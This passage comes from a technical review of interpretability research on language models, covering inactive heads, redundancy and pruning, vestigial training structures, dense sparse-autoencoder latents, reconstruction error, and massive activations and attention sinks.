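In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how common inactive heads are in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. For each input, they scored every head in up to 12 ways, set the outputs of heads with scores past a threshold to zero, and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero more than 12 per cent of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original.

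For most models, the best measure for finding inactive heads was the average length of a head's output compared with other heads in its layer. It ranked first in eight models and in the top three in 13. Looking only for heads that attend to the first token would have missed more than 7 per cent of the inactive heads, because an inactive head can also spread its attention over several tokens with small values.

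In Llama-3.1-8B, 12 per cent would be about 123 of its 1,024 heads, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads afresh for every input. The same average could arise if the same 123 heads were inactive every time or if every head were inactive on 12 per cent of inputs. A developer could permanently delete heads only in the first case.

Neurons raise the same problem. Casper and colleagues note that a unit may be removable simply because it is rarely active. To find dormant parts, researchers can search code, other languages and unusual formats for the inputs that produce the largest outputs, then repeat the removal on those inputs.

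### Redundant units and removable layers

Casper and colleagues call a unit prunable if deleting it barely changes the network's output, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in the same layer. Neither property implies the other, so a redundant unit may not be prunable.

Suppose a unit with activity u contributes 2u to the output. We can build three wider networks that compute exactly the same thing:

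| Units in the wider network | Output weights | Redundant? | Prunable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and a copy of u | 2 and 0 | Yes | Yes, by deleting the copy |
| u and an unrelated unit v | 2 and 0 | No | Yes, by deleting v |
| u and a copy of u | 51 and −49 | Yes | No |

With weights of 51 and −49, the two units still add up to 2u. But if u is 1, deleting one copy changes the output from 2 to either −49 or 51, so a researcher would probably call both units vital. To remove one safely, the researcher has to add its weight to the other's, which gives 51 − 49 = 2. Removal tests can therefore miss redundancy when copies balance each other, as well as when a backup takes over.

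Casper and colleagues found that the amount of each kind in trained image classifiers depended on how the random initial weights were set. Wider networks became more prunable under one initialization method, while their units became more correlated under another. When the researchers widened two larger designs, tolerance of random deletions grew faster than network size, and redundancy grew at about the same rate as network size.

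They measured success by how many individual predictions stayed the same, not by accuracy. If deleting a unit corrects 50 answers out of 1,000 and spoils 50 others, accuracy stays the same even though 10 per cent of the answers have changed. The 1 per cent margin on MMLU could hide such changes.

The choice of task matters even more when researchers remove a whole layer. Suppose removing a layer lowers the chance of producing each correct token from 99 to 97 per cent. On a test with one-token answers, accuracy falls by only two percentage points, and the layer looks redundant. But if a calculation needs 100 correct tokens in a row, and errors are independent, the success rate falls from 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent to 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent. A multiple-choice score is therefore poor evidence that a model can do without a layer. Researchers should also test the model on long calculations and extended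 writing.

### Saphra's argument about leftovers

Saphra argues that researchers who examine only finished models are likely to mistake structures left over from earlier in training for ones the model still uses. Early in training, language models behave much like tables of which words tend to follow which, and they learn more complicated linguistic patterns later. Structures that served the early strategy could remain after the model stops relying on it.

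Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. It claims that these neurons look essential, but that networks perform better when researchers prevent them from forming. The experiments support part of this claim.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured how selective each unit was with the index

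$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. (They also added a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A unit that averages 4 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 3/5 = 0.6. They then added a penalty on the average index to the training loss, so that networks had a reason not to develop selective units. This avoids a weakness of deleting neurons one at a time, which can miss a property that many neurons share.

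In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of the ImageNet dataset, lowering selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. In ResNet20, trained on a simpler set of images, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 made no difference to accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for selective combinations of neurons and found less selectivity there too, which suggests that the penalty used to lower selectivity had not just moved it from single neurons to combinations.

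These results show that networks can do well without such neurons, but not that the neurons are left over from earlier in training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for evidence that they are in ResNet-50. In its early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), fell over the next few, and then levelled off. Deleting the most selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, although deleting random neurons did even more damage.

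Ranadive and colleagues also applied a strong penalty at different times. Applying it from the beginning of training lowered the final accuracy significantly, but starting it after one to five epochs made little difference. They conclude that these neurons are left over from a role that mattered mainly in the first epoch. They suggest that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut to the answer early on, when the network's layers behave almost linearly.

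There is good evidence that the neurons lost importance, but weaker evidence that early training needed them. Artificially increasing selectivity in the first few epochs did not help either, and strong increases did harm, so any strong penalty might disrupt the start of training. The network also slowly recovered when the researchers lifted the penalty on selectivity after a few epochs. Saphra's statement that performance improves is too general, because the effect depends on the network, the strength of the penalty and when the penalty begins. In the last layers, selective neurons remained important throughout.

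### Following features through training

Such experiments require a property that researchers already know how to measure. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) instead followed thousands of features through 32 saved copies of two Pythia models. It used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that gives each feature one strength on a given token but a separate direction for every copy. If a feature plays no part in one of the copies, training the crosscoder shrinks the feature's direction for that copy towards zero, so the length of the direction shows when the feature appears and fades.

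Some features were present in the random network before training. They dropped and recovered around step 128 of 143,000, then gradually decayed. These are leftovers of initialisation, and they are vestigial only if they did something useful earlier in training. Most other features began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token appeared first, mostly by step 5,000, and features that help continue repeated sequences came later.

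Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the saved copies. That is nearly the maximum possible for a feature that formed at step 1,000, because 11 of the 32 copies come from before then. Features could therefore easily persist after they stopped being useful. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three features that track the phrase between subject and verb were each the largest contributor to the right verb at different times. A feature that is still present but no longer the largest contributor may be vestigial, a backup, or useful on other sentences.

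The method can produce artefacts of its own. Most features turned so sharply around step 1,000 that their directions before and after were almost perpendicular. The crosscoder treats the two directions as the same feature because they respond to the same tokens, but the model may not use them in the same way.

### When structure and ability arrive together

Saphra also worked on a case that points the other way. During training, BERT develops attention heads that link words to their grammatical neighbours, such as a verb to its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found that this pattern appears abruptly, and that right afterwards the model becomes much better at difficult grammar. They tested the connection by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically linked words. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

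| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | Accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence of two |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so suppressing the pattern throughout reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about 30 per cent. Suppressing it briefly at the start slightly improved the loss, perhaps because a competing strategy had time to develop, but the improvement was no longer significant after longer training.

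*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) points out that Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the strength of the pattern and grammatical ability across 25 BERT models with different random starts. The strength of the pattern therefore doesn't explain how good a model's grammar ends up. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pattern could still be necessary if a model needs only a certain amount of it, because when they encouraged the pattern, grammar improved before the pattern reached full strength.

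### Is BERT's grammatical attention still in use?

BERT's attention to grammatical neighbours could be structure that the finished model uses, or it could be vestigial. Suppressing it throughout training doesn't settle the question, because suppressing selective neurons from the start also harmed ResNet-50, even though that network could do without them after the first epoch.

Removing the pattern from the finished model doesn't show whether it still has a function either. Chen and colleagues note that other parts of a network may adapt to a vestigial structure, for example by cancelling its output. Removing the structure would then make the network perform worse, even though the structure no longer contributes anything.

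The deciding test is to begin suppression late, as Ranadive and colleagues did. Researchers would continue training a BERT model that has already learned grammar, now with the penalty. A second copy would train for the same length of time without the penalty. A third would train with a penalty on attention between unrelated words at similar distances, to show how much damage is caused by restricting attention at all.

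If grammatical accuracy in the first copy stayed near 0.74, or dipped and quickly returned, the pattern would probably be vestigial. If it fell towards 0.67 and stayed there while the other copies kept their accuracy, the model would still be using the pattern. A slow recovery would be harder to interpret, because the model might have needed the pattern and then learned a replacement. Researchers could check by deleting the heads whose activity changed most during the recovery. If accuracy fell again in that copy, but the same deletion did not lower it in the copy without a penalty, those heads had probably taken over the pattern's function.

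## Frequently active features and the part that feature dictionaries miss

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder should be active on only a small share of text, but some are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these frequent latents were artefacts of training, and some added a penalty to get rid of them. The rebuilt activation also always differs somewhat from the original, and this difference looked like noise.

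### Training again without the frequent latents

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. To find out where dense latents come from, they trained an autoencoder on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B after the last layer. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left.

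The new autoencoder developed hardly any dense latents, although it should have developed them again if the training procedure created them by itself. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

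The experiment shows that dense latents reflect something in Gemma's activations, but not that Gemma uses it, since a by-product of the architecture would produce the same result.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens had such a partner, and the pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and with another type of autoencoder. This is probably because a latent's strength can't be negative. If the activations have a value of 2 along a direction d on one token and −3 on the next, a latent with direction d can produce 2d but not −3d, so the autoencoder needs another latent with direction −d.

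*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this mathematically and notes that the pairs disappear when autoencoders allow negative strengths. The pairs are therefore an artefact of the autoencoder, which splits a single direction in the model into two latents. Splitting also helps explain why Gemma's dense latents are active on no more than half of all tokens, because only one latent in a pair is active at a time. However, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports one latent that was active on 99.3 per cent of samples, and its label predicted its activity poorly.

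### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues sorted Gemma's dense latents into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | One of the current topics in a particular text | When steering changes the topic, it changes to the predicted one more than 75% of the time |
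| Null space | Directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads | More than 0.2 of the length of the latent's encoder vector lies in the ten least-read directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Knowing this predicts when the latent is active, with a score above 0.75 (chance is 0.5) |
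| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

The evidence is stronger for some classes than for others. Position latents could plausibly help a model predict when a sentence will end, and the paragraph latents ignored line breaks that the researchers had inserted only for formatting. But the test shows only that the information is present. The same is true of meaningful-word latents, which are most common in the early layers.

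The researchers identified alphabet latents by multiplying each latent's direction by the unembedding matrix. These latents are dense only after the last layer, where they make up about a fifth of the dense latents. The method is more reliable there than in earlier layers because only normalisation and the unembedding remain. One alphabet latent is active on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with "r".

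Context-binding latents seem to change meaning from text to text. In one article, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and on a press conference. To test their effect, the researchers gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of text and removed the pair's direction. They then added one of the two latents at twice the strength it had shown earlier in that text, and let Gemma continue writing. Another language model judged which latent's passages the continuation resembled.

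For the 11 best-scoring pairs, the judge could not decide in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when it saw passages from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 per cent when the passages came from other texts. The latents may therefore act like a pointer to whichever topic is current. Sun and colleagues admit that the latents could instead represent some general property that is hard to put into words. For example, a direction that distinguishes the main subject from the background might produce similar results.

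Fewer than half of the dense latents fit any of the six classes. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are blends of many rarer features. A dense latent may also mix two of the model's own directions, since a penalty on the number of active latents does little to separate directions that are nearly always active together. For example, the latents that track sentences also correlate with distance from the last line break.

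### How activity that the output barely reads can change it

The null-space latents look the most like noise, because the unembedding matrix scales their directions to almost zero. Singular value decomposition ranks perpendicular directions by how much a matrix scales them. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied it to the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The scaling factor drops to almost zero around the 755th direction, so anything the model writes in the last dozen or so directions has almost no direct effect on the logits.

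Yet some neurons in GPT-2's last layer write almost entirely into these directions, and with unusually large weights. Weight decay should have shrunk those weights if they did nothing useful. The explanation is the final normalisation. Gemma's version divides the vector by its root mean square, so before learned scaling the logits are

$$W_U\,\frac{h}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^2}$$

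Every entry of h affects r, including entries that the unembedding matrix W_U doesn't use. Suppose the final vector is h = (3, 4), the only possible tokens are "is" and "are", and W_U uses only the first entry. If z is that entry after normalisation, "is" has logit z and "are" has logit −z.

| Final vector | r | z | Probability of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3.54 | 0.85 | 84.5% |
| (3, 0) | 2.12 | 1.41 | 94.4% |
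| (3, 12) | 8.75 | 0.34 | 66.5% |
| (3, 0), with r held at 3.54 | 3.54 | 0.85 | 84.5% |

Setting the second entry to zero raises the probability of "is" from about 85 to 94 per cent, even though the matrix gives that entry no weight. A larger second entry makes the model less confident but can never make "are" more likely than "is", because normalisation divides both logits by the same number.

This can lower the loss. If "is" comes next 84.5 per cent of the time, a model that gives it that probability has an average loss of 0.43, while one that gives it 94.4 per cent has an average loss of 0.50. Training could therefore favour writing a 4 in the second entry, even though that entry contains no information about which token comes next. In the classification of the previous section, such activity regulates other activity.

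The last row of the table shows how to test for this mechanism. If an activation works only through normalisation, removing it should have no effect when researchers hold the scale r at its original value. Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activity with its average on 25,600 tokens, once with the scale free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six neurons that write into the null space, it removed a large part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

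Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output (how widely the model spreads its probabilities) while rarely changing the most likely token. The team found such neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. When a text repeats itself, the neurons make GPT-2 less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss when it doesn't.

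### Entropy measurements in Gemma

Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder vector lay in the ten least-read directions after Gemma's last layer. For 99.6 per cent of the latents they examined, it was less than 0.2 of the vector's length. For a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.07. Three-quarters of the latents above 0.2 were dense, and these dense ones made up 40 per cent of all the dense latents. Labels based on outputs are useless for them because the tokens they promote most are mostly ones that rarely appeared in Gemma's training data.

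To measure their effect, the researchers replaced the activation's component along each latent's direction with a constant and recorded how the output's entropy changed. They did this on 10,000 tokens for the latents most closely aligned with the null space, and compared the results with those for 50 random latents. Some of the null-space latents changed the entropy far more than the random ones did. Removing the most influential pair lowered it, so Gemma became more confident, as in the example. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation scale fixed. The pair's activity also closely followed the entropy on ordinary text.

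Other latents in this group had a negligible effect on entropy. They could still move probability between tokens without changing the entropy, though their direct effect through the unembedding matrix is small. No attention head can use them, because they come after the last layer. They may be left over from earlier computation, since a signal stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

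Sun and colleagues suggest that one such signal marks attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention. To test this idea, researchers would have to remove the signal in a layer where attention heads can still read it. Removing it after the last layer can't test the idea because no attention heads follow.

### Why 99.96 per cent can leave a third unexplained

The principal-component latents reveal a problem with how researchers measure what a dictionary misses. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which activations vary most. In many models, it accounts for nearly all the variance because a few tokens have extremely large activations.

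The usual score for an autoencoder is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the score given earlier for natural language autoencoders. It divides the average squared length of the error x − x̂ (the activation minus its reconstruction) by that of x − x̄, where x̄ is the average activation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split this score in two. The error x − x̂ has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up. The same is true of x − x̄. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

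$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

where "content" means everything outside PC1. Autoencoders rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{content} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{total}}{1-w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 99.888 per cent, so out of every 10,000 units of variance, 9,988.8 lie along PC1 and 11.2 lie elsewhere. The autoencoder misses 3.7 of the 10,000 units, so it explains 99.96 per cent of the variance. But nearly all of those 3.7 units lie outside PC1, so the autoencoder misses about 33 per cent of the variance there (3.7 / 11.2).

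| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.50% | 98.72% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 95.33% | 20.8% |

Of the five dictionaries, Qwen's would rank first by the usual score and Gemma's last, but by content Qwen's is the worst and Gemma's is second best.

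However, "content" here only means the variance outside PC1, so the 33 per cent isn't a third of what Qwen has learned. A better measure of the harm is how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt activations. Qwen's loss rose from 2.51 to 2.63.

Delisle and Tan then removed PC1 before training the autoencoder and added it back to the reconstruction. In Qwen, this reduced the content error by 34 per cent and the increase in loss by 44 per cent. In the other models, the content error fell by only 0.8 to 4.9 per cent. The original autoencoders could use 64 latents per token, and on tokens with extremely large activations, about 63 of those were partly aligned with PC1. Some of Qwen's content was therefore missing only because PC1 left too few latents to represent it.

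The distortion also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. In Gemma Scope and its counterpart for Llama, content error is typically 2 to 5 per cent higher than total error. In Qwen Scope, a published set of dictionaries for Qwen models, it is typically about 99 times as high. Qwen Scope's developers left out extreme activations during training. When Delisle and Tan also left them out of the evaluation, dropping about 0.8 per cent of activations, the difference almost disappeared.

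### Latents that matter because they cancel

PC1 also distorts tests of which latents matter. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starts and ranked the latents by how much damage removing each one did. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another autoencoder, compared with only about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One would expect latents that are important to the model to turn up more reliably than others.

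A small example shows why it may not. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and an activation is (6, 0). An autoencoder can rebuild it with one latent of direction (1, 0) at strength 6. It can also use two slanted latents, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 5:

$$5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 5\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (3, 4) + (3, -4) = (6, 0)$$

The parts of the two latents outside PC1 cancel. A space with thousands of dimensions has many slanted sets like this, and each training run can produce a different one. If researchers remove one of the two latents, the reconstruction becomes (3, −4) or (3, 4), which has a large component outside PC1 that the original activation lacked.

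To confirm that this causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. This reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models. The model need not contain these cancelling parts, so the latents seem important mainly because of how the autoencoder rebuilds PC1.

The two slanted latents need a combined strength of 10, while a single aligned one needs only 6, so a penalty on total strength should discourage slanted sets. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of top latents with a match in another autoencoder rose from 6 to 95 per cent, and reconstruction stayed about as accurate.

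Using the ranking to choose features can fail badly. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the 50 highest-ranked latents. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking, it worked in 9, 32 and 4 per cent of cases respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, it worked in about 65 per cent of cases either way.

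### What the missing part contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error vector itself, using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. PC1 distorts scores for these dictionaries very little, and the study also left out the first 200 tokens of each text.

Researchers have tried to predict each error vector from the original activation with a linear map. Suppose activations have two entries, and the dictionary's only latent covers the first entry but stays at zero when that entry is below 1. The dictionary then reconstructs (2, 5) as (2, 0), leaving an error of (0, 5), and reconstructs (0.5, 5) as (0, 0), leaving an error of (0.5, 5). A linear map can predict the 5 by copying the second entry. It can't predict the first entry's error exactly, because that error equals the entry when the entry is below 1 and is 0 otherwise.

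In the real models, the linear map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error vectors on new text, depending on the dictionary. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 per cent of its variation explained. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same tokens.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the error is a sum of three things:

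$$x - \hat x = \text{missing features} + \text{dense structure} + \text{introduced error}$$

Missing features are ordinary features with no entry in the dictionary. Dense structure is anything in the activations that a sum of a few directions can't capture, such as noise or features with a more complicated shape. Introduced error comes from the autoencoder, for example when it gives a latent the wrong strength.

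Missing features probably account for much of the predictable part of the error, which shrinks as dictionaries grow. Engels and colleagues tested this by training new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on the predictable part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the unpredictable part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher for interpretability. Both differences are consistent with this explanation, but they are small.

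Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trend to ever larger dictionaries and found that some predictable error would remain. This would make sense if the activations contain dense structure that no number of additional sparse features could describe, but the extrapolation assumes that the trend continues.

The unpredictable part of the error, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents per token stayed fixed. This suggests that the autoencoder introduces much of it. Engels and colleagues then kept the same dictionary but used a better method to choose the latents' strengths. Total error fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the unpredictable part hardly changed. If the autoencoder does introduce that part, poorly chosen strengths are not the main reason.

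Engels and colleagues tested their method of separating the sources on artificial data. They used the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of real activations, so that they knew every feature, and added known amounts of noise before or after the autoencoder. Their estimates of dense structure and introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. But the method failed on activations built from random directions. It therefore works only if real activations resemble the reconstructions, and the two differ by the part that the autoencoder misses.

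### What happens when the error is put back

Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on activations reconstructed by a feature dictionary and added back either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the reconstruction error. Restoring each part recovered some of the lost accuracy, roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the model's output depends on both.

The error may not contain anything especially important, since changing an activation by the same amount in another direction might do similar harm. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that reconstructions damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. But in follow-up studies, the gap disappeared when researchers instead changed the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. As with the shuffled genomes, the conclusion depends on which properties of the real data the random baseline preserves.

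### Error terms in circuit graphs

A circuit graph shows which features influence which others on the way to an output. A graph built only from the dictionary's latents would describe a model that runs on reconstructions and predicts text less well than the real one. Researchers usually add the error ε = x − x̂, where x is the original activation and x̂ its reconstruction, back to each reconstruction so the model behaves as it normally would. Each ε becomes a node in the graph, and researchers can estimate its effect from the gradient, as they do for features.

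Suppose a model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" is 5 points higher after "The dogs" than after "The dog". If differences in labelled features account for 3.5 points and differences in the autoencoder's error account for 1.5, then 30 per cent of the effect passes through an error node that has no label. That node may combine missing features, dense structure and mistakes by the autoencoder, so its effect can't be assigned to a single unknown part of the model.

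Engels and colleagues tried to trace the error to its sources. They could predict up to about 10 per cent of the error in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B using dictionaries for the preceding attention, feed-forward and residual activations. This would let researchers connect a little of an error node to earlier features, but most of it would remain unexplained.

Error nodes can also interfere with tests of the features around them. When Delisle and Tan edited latents to switch between "is" and "are", they left the original sentence's error unchanged. If that error contained information about the subject's number, it would have worked against the edit. Researchers could check this by also swapping in the error from the other sentence. If the verb then switches much more often, the dictionary is missing something that the model uses for agreement.

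## Very large activations and attention sinks

The activations that distort the scores of sparse autoencoders, known as massive activations, occur at only a few tokens, nearly always including the first token of the text. Many attention heads also direct most of their attention to these tokens, even when they are irrelevant to the text that follows, which makes them attention sinks. Zeroing massive activations in a trained model can ruin its performance, yet models trained without them can predict text just as well. It is therefore unclear whether this activity has a function or is a by-product of the transformer's design.

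### Size and position

Massive activations can reach 10,000 times the median activation, according to *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025). They occur in a few channels (entries of the residual stream), which spike together in nearly fixed proportions.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, located where these spikes begin and end. (This is a different team from the Sun and colleagues who studied dense latents.) In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward network of the second of 32 layers writes the spikes into the stream, and the feed-forward network of layer 31 cancels them by adding similar amounts with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the spikes last from layer 7 of 36 until the last two layers. The layers in between typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times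 smaller to these channels, so the spikes stay in the stream.

Attention sinks are just as widespread. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other common models the first token often receives more attention than any other token in 98 per cent of heads. Full stops and line breaks can also be sinks, as can separator tokens in BERT and plain background patches in image models. A token that receives a lot of attention because it is informative doesn't count as a sink.

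Very large activations cause problems for developers who round activations to save memory. If 255 evenly spaced levels cover the range from −3,800 to 3,800, neighbouring levels are about 30 apart, and every activation between −15 and 15 becomes zero.

### How a first token becomes a sink

The first token in a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, so in every head it attends only to itself. For this token, attention reduces to a fixed matrix multiplication, which in the early layers pushes almost any first token in the same direction. Sun and colleagues tried every token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary in first position, and 127,956 of the 128,256 developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks later in a text can develop them in the same way, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

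The spike itself usually comes from a feed-forward network. In Llama and Qwen models, this network computes

$$W_{down}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,h)\odot W_{up}\,h\big)$$

Here h is the network's normalised input vector, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the spike in Llama-3.2-1B back to a single entry of h, channel 894. In one example, this channel was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the other four. All other entries for the first token were below 2 in absolute value. When one channel dominates h, both factors in the formula grow in proportion to it, so their product grows with its square. A value of 8.8, which is 11 times 0.8, therefore gives a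 product about 121 times as large. The matrix W_down then turns this product into large values in a few output channels, which can reach about 400.

To test this, the researchers fed the network random vectors. The output had massive activations when they put the largest entry in channel 894, but not when they put it in channel 0 or channel 1,742. They found a similar channel in five other models, though in three of them its value has to be strongly negative.

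The next step is normalisation, which divides the vector by its root mean square before attention reads it. Suppose the stream has only four channels, the first two of which spike:

| | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| First token of one text | (800, −400, 3, 1) | (1.789, −0.894, 0.007, 0.002) |
| First token of another text | (800, −400, −2, 4) | (1.789, −0.894, −0.004, 0.009) |

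The last two channels differ between the texts, but normalisation shrinks them almost to zero. Attention therefore receives nearly the same vector at every spike token and computes nearly the same key from it. If a head's queries generally align better with this key than with other keys, the spike token gets a high score regardless of the text.

Anand and colleagues tested whether the direction of a token's vector matters in a Llama model adapted to recognise speech from sound and video. When they turned an ordinary token's vector to point the same way as the first token's, without changing its length, the ordinary token became a sink and developed massive activations. Turning a sink's vector towards that of the nearest ordinary token removed both the sink and its massive activations.

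### Disagreements about the mechanism

Sun and colleagues derived the squaring by assuming that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged at spike tokens. Mao and colleagues found this roughly true in only one of six models, Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.23. The dispute is smaller than it seems, because Sun and colleagues worked out the details on Llama 2 7B and said the details differ in other models. In both explanations, the output also grows with the square of the input.

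In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the normalisation before the feed-forward network a larger role. When they removed this normalisation from the layer where the spike appears in Qwen3-4B, the spike remained but was much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward network instead, large activations appeared but faded in later layers.

The teams also disagree about where the spike starts. Shi and colleagues place the start in layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Mao and colleagues place it in the second layer of a DeepSeek model made by further training a Llama model of the same size. The further training might have moved it, but the teams also define where the spike starts differently.

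Channel 894 does not fully explain why the first token is an attention sink. Mao and colleagues overwrote this channel for the first token of ten sentences and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. The share was normally 0.89. It stayed there when they set the channel to 0, and fell to 0.46 only when they set it to −7.5 or lower. Testing the channel with zero ablation alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the sink doesn't depend on it. But ordinary tokens have values near 0 in this channel and are not sinks, so something else must also distinguish the first token.

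A score of 0.46 also doesn't mean that half of the sink survived, because evenly spread attention would already give the first token a score of 0.29 in a ten-token sentence. Early tokens raise this baseline, since the first token can attend only to itself and the second only to itself and the first.

The most important disagreement is about whether massive activations cause attention sinks. Shi and colleagues argue that they do, and that softmax does not. Sun and colleagues hold that sinks and massive activations usually occur together because of design choices, and that either can exist without the other. Experiments on finished models can't settle this because they only show how one particular design works after training.

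### Four readings of what they do

Some researchers regard massive activations as a fixed bias, a constant that a network adds whatever its input, because the normalised spike is nearly constant. Sun and colleagues call massive activations "implicit parameters", because the model computes them anew for each text but could almost have stored them. Mingjie Sun and his colleagues, who named massive activations in 2024, proposed an early version of this reading.

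Another reading is that sinks let a head do nothing. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must still attend to something when no token is relevant. If it attends to a sink with a tiny value vector, its output is close to zero, as in the dormant heads described earlier. If the sink's value vector is constant but not tiny, the head adds a bias instead, so the same sink could provide a bias in one head and let another do nothing.

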